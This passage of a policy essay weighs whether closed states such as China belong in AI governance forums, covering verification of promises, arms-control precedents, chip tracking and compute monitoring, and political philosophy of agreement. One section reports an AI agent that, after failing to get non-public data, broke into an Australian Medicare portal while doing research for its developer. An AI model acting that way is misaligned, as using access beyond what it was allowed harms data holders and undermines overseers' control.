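|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
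| Russia | 12 | No | No | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vietnam | 20 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The scores predict very little about which states belong to these forums. China and Saudi Arabia have the same score, but only Saudi Arabia is in GPAI. The forums have shunned Russia most openly, although V-Dem ranks it above the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Open states can also be outside, as Brazil was when it attended the friends group's 2026 meeting only as an observer.

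Alignment with the United States is a better explanation, though the friends group requires less than that. It gave a prominent place to both Laos and Cambodia, which are close to China. War doesn't disqualify a state either, since Cambodia and Thailand fought over their border in 2025 and both belong. Russia and China are alike in that the G7 governments regard Russia as a military threat and China as their main rival. A closed state that is neither seems to be welcome in the less demanding forums, even if it has good relations with Beijing.

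Five states are too few to separate the possible causes. The two Gulf monarchies are rich, friendly to Washington and eager to buy American technology, and any of these could explain their treatment. Russia is closed, hostile to the G7 and at war with a country the G7 supports. Because the war began long after Russia's political system had closed, comparing its treatment before and after the war began helps separate the effects of the two. No other state in the table allows such a comparison.

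Membership lists also don't distinguish governments that were refused from those that never asked to join. The military summits are known to have deliberately excluded Russia, but there is no public sign that China ever applied to GPAI or wanted to join the friends group of a G7 project. The names of refused applicants, and the reasons members gave for refusing them, would be much better evidence of what "shared values" means in practice.

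## Whether promises by closed governments can be checked

When a government makes a promise in a forum, the other members need a way to check whether it keeps its word. Liz Truss opposed inviting China to Bletchley Park because she was sure China would not keep its word.

### How openness exposes a broken promise

Suppose a government has promised that its companies will test every frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons. One company skips the test so that it can release its model before a rival does. In an open society, foreigners might find out like this:

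1. An engineer who knows about the skipped test tells a regulator or a journalist. Whistleblower laws may protect her job, and she is unlikely to go to prison.
2. The journalist compares her story with the safety framework in which the company promised to run the test.
3. Legislators read the article and summon the company's managers.
4. Someone whom the model has harmed sues, and a court orders the company to hand over internal emails.
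5. Foreign diplomats read the article, the transcript of the hearing and the emails.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, strengthens the second step. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), frontier AI companies under the law choose how to manage risk and disclose the evidence behind their methods, and government bodies have powers to check their claims.

A closed system hides the government's own violations much better than it hides a company's. A Chinese engineer could report the skipped test to the internet regulator, which might well punish the company, and Beijing can probably make companies obey a rule if it wants to. But if the ministry knows about the skipped test and doesn't mind, foreign governments would hear of it only if somebody in China defied the ministry. An engineer who spoke to a foreign journalist would risk prosecution under broad laws on state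 secrets and espionage. Editors and judges answer to the party, and the legislature doesn't hold hostile hearings.

### When cheating pays

A simple model needs three numbers. G is what a government gains from a violation that nobody detects. L is what it loses if others catch it, for example through sanctions or because its rivals abandon the agreement. The probability that they catch it is p. If keeping the promise counts as zero, a violation brings the government on average

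(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is negative, so that violating does not pay, when

p > G / (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 40, to use invented numbers, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2, so cheating brings an average loss once the others have a better than one-in-five chance of catching it. At p = 0.1 the cheat gains 5 on average, and at p = 0.3 it loses 5.

Openness raises p, the chance that a violation is exposed. If whistleblowers, the press, legislators and courts each had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, p would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the government silenced three of the four, p would fall to 10% and the government would benefit from cheating. In practice the four are not independent. Courts and legislators often act on what a newspaper has printed, so a government that controls the press weakens the others too.

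The penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. A government that breaks a non-binding declaration may suffer only embarrassment. If L is 1 and G is still 10, the others need a 91% chance of catching it to deter it. A government that expected a secret model to give it a lasting military advantage might put G at 1,000, and then even the original penalty of 40 would deter it only if p were above 96%.

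The model also assumes that a government gains nothing from a violation once others detect it. This is optimistic for AI, since a government that has finished training a forbidden model can keep it. If the government keeps all of G even when caught, the threat of detection deters cheating only when p × L is greater than G. In the illustration, this raises the required chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.25. If G is larger than L, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

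Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a government that wants to cheat will also look for the weakest point in the checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre and a 10% chance in a hidden one, the government would use the hidden one and p would be 10%. The exception is a government that cheats a little in several places, since small violations can add up to a large one.

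### Do autocrats pay at home for breaking their word?

Part of L can come from a leader's own country. In a 1994 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked how a leader in a crisis can persuade an opponent that a threat is serious, given that anyone can bluff. His answer was "audience costs". A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down looks weak or incompetent at home and may lose office. The opponent knows this and takes the threat more seriously. Fearon thought democratic leaders could probably create such costs more easily, because voters can vote them out. If the same is true of promises, a democracy's public promises are more credible than an autocracy's.

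In 2008, Jessica Weeks disputed the idea that democracies have an advantage in making credible threats. She argued that most autocrats also answer to an audience, such as party bosses, generals or relatives. This audience can create audience costs if its members can act together against the leader, dislike his backing down, and are visible enough that foreigners can see he is at risk. Weeks looked at how often the targets of military threats and shows of force responded in kind. Democracies had no significant advantage over most types of autocracy. Targets responded in kind to one-party states about as often as to democracies, but more often to dictators who had removed everyone capable of challenging them.

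China was a fairly clear example of a one-party state when Weeks wrote. Since then, Xi Jinping has abolished the presidential term limit and purged many senior officials and generals. Party elites may still be able to punish him, but foreign diplomats can't easily tell whether they can. By Weeks's reasoning, China's promises have probably become less credible under Xi.

Later critics doubted that audience costs matter much for any government. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders avoid making threats so clear that they cannot back down, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided their outcomes. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed in 2012 that the standard datasets included many disputes in which nobody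 had made a real threat. When they counted only real threats, democracies were no more successful than autocracies. Their criticism weakens Weeks's evidence, which came from this kind of data, but is consistent with her conclusion.

This dispute may matter less for AI than it seems to. Unlike backing down from a threat, skipping a safety test can be done in secret, and no audience can punish a leader for something it doesn't know about. Even if voters found out, they might not object, and many Americans might applaud a president who broke an AI agreement with China.

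### Missiles, germs and a reactor

The Soviet Union was more closed than China is today, yet it kept one major promise under inspection. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, it and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Soviet leaders had resisted inspections on their territory for decades, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union to keep a long-range missile, the SS-25, that looked like the banned SS-20 from the outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by measuring neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

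Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it by secretly running an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Other governments learned the programme's true scale from defectors around 1990, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The same government kept its promise about missiles, which foreigners could count, unlike germs. AI is more like germs in this respect, because no instrument can measure how dangerous a model is in the way that the neutron detector identified a warhead.

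The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others quickly of an accident whose radiation may cross borders, and the Soviet Union joined it. The convention is probably the closest precedent for the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026.

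The convention has not ended secrecy. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that had probably come from the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state has reported one. In both cases, foreigners found out because wind carried radioactive material to their detectors. An AI agent that breaks into foreign networks also leaves evidence abroad, but a dangerous model that stays inside a Chinese laboratory does not.

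### A virus, a hacking pledge and a telephone

After China concealed the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments strengthened the duty to report outbreaks, and China's handling of COVID-19 tested that duty. States must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. Three days later, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. A Shanghai team published the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission. Officials confirmed only on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

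Local officials had reasons to hide the outbreak from Beijing as well as from foreigners, so the central government may have learned of it late. The AI incident channel carries the same risk. Governments revised the reporting rules in 2024, but the WHO still cannot enter a country without its consent.

The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking started better. Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies. American officials had signalled that they were preparing sanctions, so breaking the promise would have had consequences. Private security companies could also detect many of the intrusions. One company, FireEye, reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun in 2014, before the pledge. In late 2018 a National Security Agency official said China was well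 outside the agreement, and American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers. China denied the accusations. A trade war had begun by then, and China may have felt it had less to lose.

China's record of answering calls during military crises is worse. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. China had already suspended several military channels over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it restored them only after Xi met Joe Biden in November 2023.

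*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American policy institute IAPS, would adapt the same telephone link for incidents involving military AI. China broke no promise by declining the 2023 call, because having the link doesn't oblige either side to answer. The United States knew immediately that China hadn't answered that call, but it might never know if China had an AI accident to report and did not call.

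### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

A company in an open society can also be slow to report an accident. OpenAI needed nearly three months to tell Australia that one of its AI agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
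| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the government uses for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

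OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach, whereas the Soviet Union stayed silent about Chernobyl for less than three days. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI may not have noticed the breach for the first 54 days, but it then waited another four weeks. Australia had no equivalent of the Swedish detectors, and its government might still not know about the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

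Openness mattered more afterwards. Journalists obtained the email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). In November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Australians can now see how slowly both the company and their own government reacted. China's government would be very unlikely to publish such a record.

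### Finding the chips

When someone asked JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes this remark to explain why governments need verification methods that don't depend on trust.

Most proposals begin with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and inspectors can count them. Baker and colleagues divide the work into four questions:

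1. Did the developer produce its declared models in the way it claims?
2. Do those models have the required properties, such as a passing result on a safety test?
3. Can the developer account for everything its known data centres did?
4. Does anyone have hidden data centres?

Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. This is feasible because few companies make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas sensitive nuclear goods have six to 59 manufacturers each, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Tracking will become harder if China builds its own chip supply, because foreign inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories.

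The larger gap is in the chips that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but located the data centres of only 15%. The paper estimates that on the order of a million chips remain unaccounted for, enough for a very large hidden site.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks fairly ordinary, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips,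 although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the training limit that governments agree on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the American non-profit MIRI, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Two other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁷. The table gives rough times for a hidden site to reach each limit, assuming every chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

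| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Visibility if nobody conceals it | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Satellites find it | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites mostly find it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other buildings | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a container | 10 months | 800 years |

Satellites alone can't enforce the lower limit, which helps explain why the MIRI draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The higher limit is far easier to check, but it may soon permit dangerous models, because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations each year. Developers can also train one model across several sites, each too small to attract attention.

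For this reason, some researchers also want to restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including ways to find secret projects. Such projects seem harder to find than data centres, because researchers can work on an idea without thousands of chips.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors need to know what a data centre does as well as where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says they could start visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras right away. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor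 sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor doesn't learn what the chip is computing.

Inspectors can use power meters to see how hard the chips are working and compare the readings with the work the company has declared. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can distinguish training from other work if a government tries to disguise the training. They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside it. They could still answer users' questions, but they couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run.

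The most direct check is to repeat part of a declared training run and see whether the result matches. Both governments would have to trust the data centre that repeats it, because it would handle the developer's code and data. The *Fingerprinting* paper tries to reduce this need for trust by recording a fingerprint (a short code computed from the data) of everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. The fingerprints are evidence of what the chips did, but someone still has to check whether the agreement allowed it.

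| Method | Main technical gap | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Existing chips with no known owner | Where armed forces and spy agencies keep their computing power |
| Data centre inspection | Hidden sites | The site's layout and security, and perhaps its models |
| Power monitoring | Disguised training runs | When a company starts a large run, and its size |
| Repeating a training run | No data centre that both sides trust | Code, training data and the model itself |
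| Whistleblowers and interviews | A few loyal people can keep a secret | Whatever the person knows |

The checks that give the strongest proof of compliance also reveal the most secrets, which Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call the "transparency-security tradeoff" in *Verification for International AI Governance*. American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, and an inspector who learned where China's army keeps its chips would have a list of targets. Open societies also guard their secrets. For example, the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

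Engineers hope to avoid much of the tradeoff with sealed hardware that runs a test and reveals only whether the model passed. Some Nvidia chips already have a version of this, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it may not withstand attack by a well-resourced government.

### Which methods would work in a closed society

Baker and colleagues think that governments could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on hardware (security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters) and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies). The hardware layers will probably remain easy to get round until engineers have done much more research and testing. Governments could start using the human layers much sooner.

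Whistleblowers and interviews work worst in closed societies. An engineer in Hangzhou who reported a secret training run to foreign inspectors would have to rely on the Chinese government's promise not to punish her or her family, which the inspectors would have no good way to check. Sensors and chips would work much the same in Hangzhou as in Virginia, provided the inspectors could get to them and make sure nobody had tampered with them.

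Spies can look for broken promises without the other government's permission. But outsiders can't easily check what intelligence agencies report, and those reports can be very wrong, as American claims about Iraqi weapons were in 2003.

Monitoring can also help a closed government control its own people. If chips recorded everything they did and the state could read the records, it would have a new way to watch its critics. Baker and colleagues recommend confining the checks to large-scale computing, which would exempt most ordinary users.

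Harack and colleagues estimate which agreements governments could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

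The estimates are for 2025 and assume fairly difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms. They suggest that governments could verify a rule on training frontier models well before they could verify the understanding on military decisions that Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen. That understanding would be harder to check because a drone with a human operator can look exactly like one without an operator.

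Even with better detection, somebody would still have to impose the penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow a violation and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If neither government is willing to punish the other, the penalty L is close to zero and excellent detection won't deter much.

On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on these problems, Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). They discuss how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that the other side can check, and how the two countries could together develop tools that both trust. Joint development matters because neither government is likely to accept a sealed device that only the other has built. Even without a treaty, a Chinese and an American laboratory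 could begin by trying to verify a small, harmless training run, and each could then try to cheat.

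## Whether shared political values should be a condition of taking part

Chinese and American researchers can try to verify a small training run together without agreeing about elections. Other kinds of cooperation may need more common ground, and people who work on AI governance disagree about how much a forum should require. Some want every major AI power to take part, some want democracies to settle their own rules first, and some would decide who takes part subject by subject.

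### Include every major developer

The basic argument for inclusion is that a rule on dangerous models does little if it leaves out a country that builds them. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) adds that without cooperation, competing states and companies may spend too little on safety. Its co-authors include Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist who later helped found China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

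They think misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between China and the West than people suppose. For example, Western writers often described China's social credit system as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens, when it was several separate schemes. Chinese researchers usually read English, but few Western researchers read Chinese, so the West misses much of what Chinese experts write about AI ethics.

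The point about social credit is fair, but better translation would not settle every disagreement. The same paper mentions China's use of AI to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and a clearer account of that would probably increase mistrust. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements about the individual and the state will remain, but argue that governments can still cooperate because they need common rules only on some subjects.

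Chinese authors usually add that the UN should be at the centre of global AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that one country's rules can't effectively constrain a technology that crosses borders and affects every country. It takes models from nuclear safety, climate science, trade and public health, where international bodies admit governments of every political type. Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh jointly led the programme behind the report. Most contributors work for Chinese companies, universities or state bodies, but a few are Western academics.

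Some people who want China included do not trust its government. Scher and colleagues, researchers at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that would cap the size of training runs and rely on a coalition led by the United States and China. They treat the lack of trust between the two countries as a reason for verification rather than for excluding either.

### Democracies first

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for starting with democracies. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed an "entente strategy" that would work roughly like this:

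1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, develops AI quickly and keeps chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries.
2. It uses AI to gain clear military superiority.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy.
4. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer.

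The argument depends on a fear that AI could make dictatorship permanent. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), points out that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and some people refuse. Armed drones wouldn't, and a model that read everyone's messages could list every citizen who disagreed with the government. If he is right, neither foreigners nor Chinese citizens could later correct the mistake of letting China take the lead in AI, whereas ordinary diplomacy assumes that a bad government will eventually change or fall.

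Amodei's company, Anthropic, has likewise written that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes", must lead in developing AI so that they can shape its rules. Anthropic also gains commercially when Chinese competitors can't buy chips, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

Amodei has since changed the terms on which closed states could take part. In a June 2026 essay, he still wanted a coalition that denied chips to adversaries, but it would gradually admit countries "less naturally aligned" with democracies if they met its standards. One standard is that members reject AI-powered repression. A monarchy could in principle meet it, because it concerns how a government uses AI rather than how it came to power.

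Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of AI progress, and that democratic governments then "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments" as far as they can verify compliance. He added that the steps need not come strictly in order, so democracies could talk to China before finishing their own agreement.

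In the September essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser argued that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". But Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a missile treaty with it four years later. The adviser's stronger argument draws on a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against a common threat. A leader who has spent years warning voters about China may struggle to persuade them to accept an agreement with it.

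Critics also attack the plan itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so a country that races to build it first may lose control of it. The magazine Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points to America's recent use of force.

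The other members would also need to trust the coalition leader's commitment to democratic values. V-Dem stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy for 2025, and the American government rejects the global governance that Amodei's last step would require. Under a strict membership standard, the United States might not clearly qualify, even though it has the most computing power.

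### Safety with everyone, rights among the like-minded

A third approach chooses a forum's members according to its subject. Governments would discuss biological weapons and AI models that escape human control with every country that builds frontier AI, but they would write rules on surveillance, privacy and elections with countries that already accept limits on state power.

Proposals for American policy come close to this. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to develop guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the technical side. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, another think tank, urged the two governments to discuss loss of control and the speed of AI development despite their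 distrust. It did not expect a treaty, but thought it "far more foolish" not to explore the opportunity.

Supporters of the other two positions accept part of this. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think countries could reasonably set different standards for AI in healthcare, where cultures weigh the trade-offs differently, but need common ones for military uses. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

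At Bletchley Park in 2023, Britain signed a declaration with China that mentioned human rights, but did not list China in the session on testing frontier models. This was almost the reverse of a division by subject, under which testing would have been the part to discuss with China. Britain may have worried that Chinese officials would learn too much about Western models. That is a reasonable concern, but it is about secrets, not political values, and a government could have it about a democracy too.

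### How governments can agree without sharing reasons

Political philosophers considered this question long before it arose for AI. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls asked which societies liberal democracies should accept as equals. He thought they should accept some undemocratic societies, which he called "decent". A decent society has no aggressive aims abroad, respects basic human rights, and has judges who sincerely believe the law serves the common good. It need not hold free elections, but it must consult its main social groups, allow dissent and answer it seriously.

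By Rawls's standard, a Freedom House score is the wrong test of membership, because much of it measures political rights that he did not require. China would still fail his standard. In 2022 the UN's human rights office found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity, and people who dissent publicly in China risk prison instead of getting an answer from the government. Amodei's June standard is similar to Rawls's, since an undemocratic government that treats its people tolerably would meet both.

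But Rawls was describing who belongs to a community of mutual respect, and a government can make a deal with a state outside that community. His earlier book *Political Liberalism* (1993) helps distinguish the kinds of deal. In an "overlapping consensus", people with different religions or philosophies support the same principles, each for their own moral reasons, so the agreement lasts even if the balance of power shifts. In a "modus vivendi", they keep to the terms because neither side is strong enough to get better ones, so the agreement may end when that balance changes.

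In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on how to settle a particular case without agreeing on the theory behind it. One judge may uphold a speed limit because it saves lives and another because the legislature passed it. Sunstein called the opposite situation, in which people share a general principle but disagree about what it covers, an incompletely specified agreement. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about whether abortion is murder.

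| Kind of agreement | What the parties share | What keeps it in place | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus | Principles | Each party's own moral convictions | Human rights, on both Buddhist and Western grounds |
| Modus vivendi | Terms | The balance of power or fear | A truce between rival armies |
| Incompletely theorised | A specific decision | The decision is useful to all | A ban on models that help make a pathogen |
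| Incompletely specified | General words | Nobody has to apply them | "AI should be safe" |

Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They think such an agreement suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. They were writing about researchers, some of whom worry about present harms such as biased algorithms and others about future catastrophes. But both conditions seem to hold between governments too, since Washington and Beijing won't settle their differences over political philosophy in the next few years. Governments also need verification, because one may sign and then cheat.

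ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had applied both Rawls's and Sunstein's ideas across cultures a year earlier. They reply to the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who objected that norms with several incompatible justifications may be too "thin" to demand anything. They think a norm that people support from several moral traditions is sturdier than one with a single foundation, but they agree with Wong that an agreement reached for reasons with little moral content would be concerning.

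Most American agreements with China are probably a modus vivendi, which rests on each side's interests rather than on shared values. Both governments want to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but neither has much reason to care about the other's moral grounds for it. Such an agreement can still be worth having. The missile treaty between Washington and Moscow was largely a modus vivendi, and both sides destroyed the missiles it covered.

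The treaty banning nuclear weapons is weak evidence that countries can reach practical agreement without consensus on fundamental ethics, though the cross-cultural paper cites it as proof. No country that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so it shows agreement mainly among states that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

### A pathogen and a protest

Suppose the United States and China negotiate the following rule. Before a company releases a model, testers check whether it gives a beginner meaningful help in making a dangerous pathogen. If it does, the company may not release it.

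American officials might support a rule against AI models helping people make biological weapons because they have a duty to protect individual lives, while Chinese officials might support it because an epidemic would threaten social order and the party's authority. Neither reason is part of the rule. Testers in Shanghai and London could ask a model the same questions, and biologists in both cities would mostly mark the same answers as dangerous. China's non-binding safety framework already lists misuse of AI for biological weapons as a risk.

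Stix and Maas warn that agreements like this can be brittle because nobody has worked out their limits. Here, governments might disagree about whether the rule covers their own laboratories. A government that fears terrorists would want to exempt its military researchers, whom it trusts, while one that fears the pathogen itself would not, because pathogens can escape from any laboratory. The two could sign the same rule and discover years later that they had understood it differently.

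Suppose the participants agree that models must produce only "safe content". China's 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, lists 31 content risks that companies should test for. The first category of risks is violation of those values. The table gives the answers that regulators would probably want.

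| A user's request | Regulator in an open society | China's regulator |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a virus spread more easily between people | Refuse | Refuse |
| A fake email to steal hospital passwords | Refuse | Refuse |
| What soldiers did around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 | Answer accurately | Refuse, or give the official version |
| A plan for a peaceful march against the government | Help | Refuse |

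A model that passed the Chinese test would fail the other on the last two requests, and vice versa. The two governments would have agreed only on a phrase. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, because a vague agreement discourages people from discussing their differences without producing a usable rule. They recommend agreeing on something like a certificate based on named tests.

*Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that many participants in interviews about AI ethics said international frameworks fail in other countries because words such as "harm" and "appropriateness" carry cultural assumptions. Culture does explain many disputes, such as those over nudity or religion, but it is a poor explanation for the third row of the table. Taiwan shares much of China's culture, and people there can discuss 1989 freely. The Chinese answer comes from a government rule that Chinese citizens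 had no chance to vote on.

The pathogen rule also makes it harder to blame differing values for the lack of progress. China did not endorse the Seoul ministerial statement, even though the statement covered biological weapons, the subject on which countries can most easily agree for different reasons. China is very unlikely to have objected because it views plagues differently. Neither requiring shared values nor dropping that requirement would have removed the obstacle.

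### Does talking to a government excuse what it does?

Human rights campaigners have long worried that foreign visits and joint declarations help a repressive government look respectable. State media can publicize a meeting and leave out any criticism made in private, and dissidents may conclude that the world has accepted the people who jailed their friends. Dialogues on AI carry the further risk that the expertise shared may be useful for policing and censorship. For example, a better method for making a model refuse requests can also be used to make it refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

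The World Internet Conference report shows how a dialogue can inadvertently lend approval to a government's rules. It describes China's 2023 rules as a way to "effectively mitigate" the risks of AI, without distinguishing fraud and deepfakes from political speech. The foreign contributors may not agree with every sentence, but a Chinese official can now cite an international report that presents those rules as safety measures.

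One reply is that Western governments already trade with China and receive its leaders, so a technical meeting on pathogens gives its government little additional legitimacy. This argument is convincing for working sessions between experts, which attract little publicity. It is less convincing for a summit hosted by a closed state, such as the one the United Arab Emirates plans for 2028.

A better reply comes from the Cold War. In 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and Western critics accused President Ford of giving in. But the text also contained promises on human rights, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to document the government's violations of those promises. Dissidents in Czechoslovakia cited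 the same text in their manifesto, Charter 77.

The Soviet authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp, and arrests had broken up his group by 1982. Still, opponents of the Soviet government could quote the agreement, even though critics had called it a gift to Moscow. Chinese dissidents tried something similar in 2008 with Charter 08, which pointed out that China had signed human rights treaties. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of its main authors, to eleven years in prison, and he died in custody in 2017.

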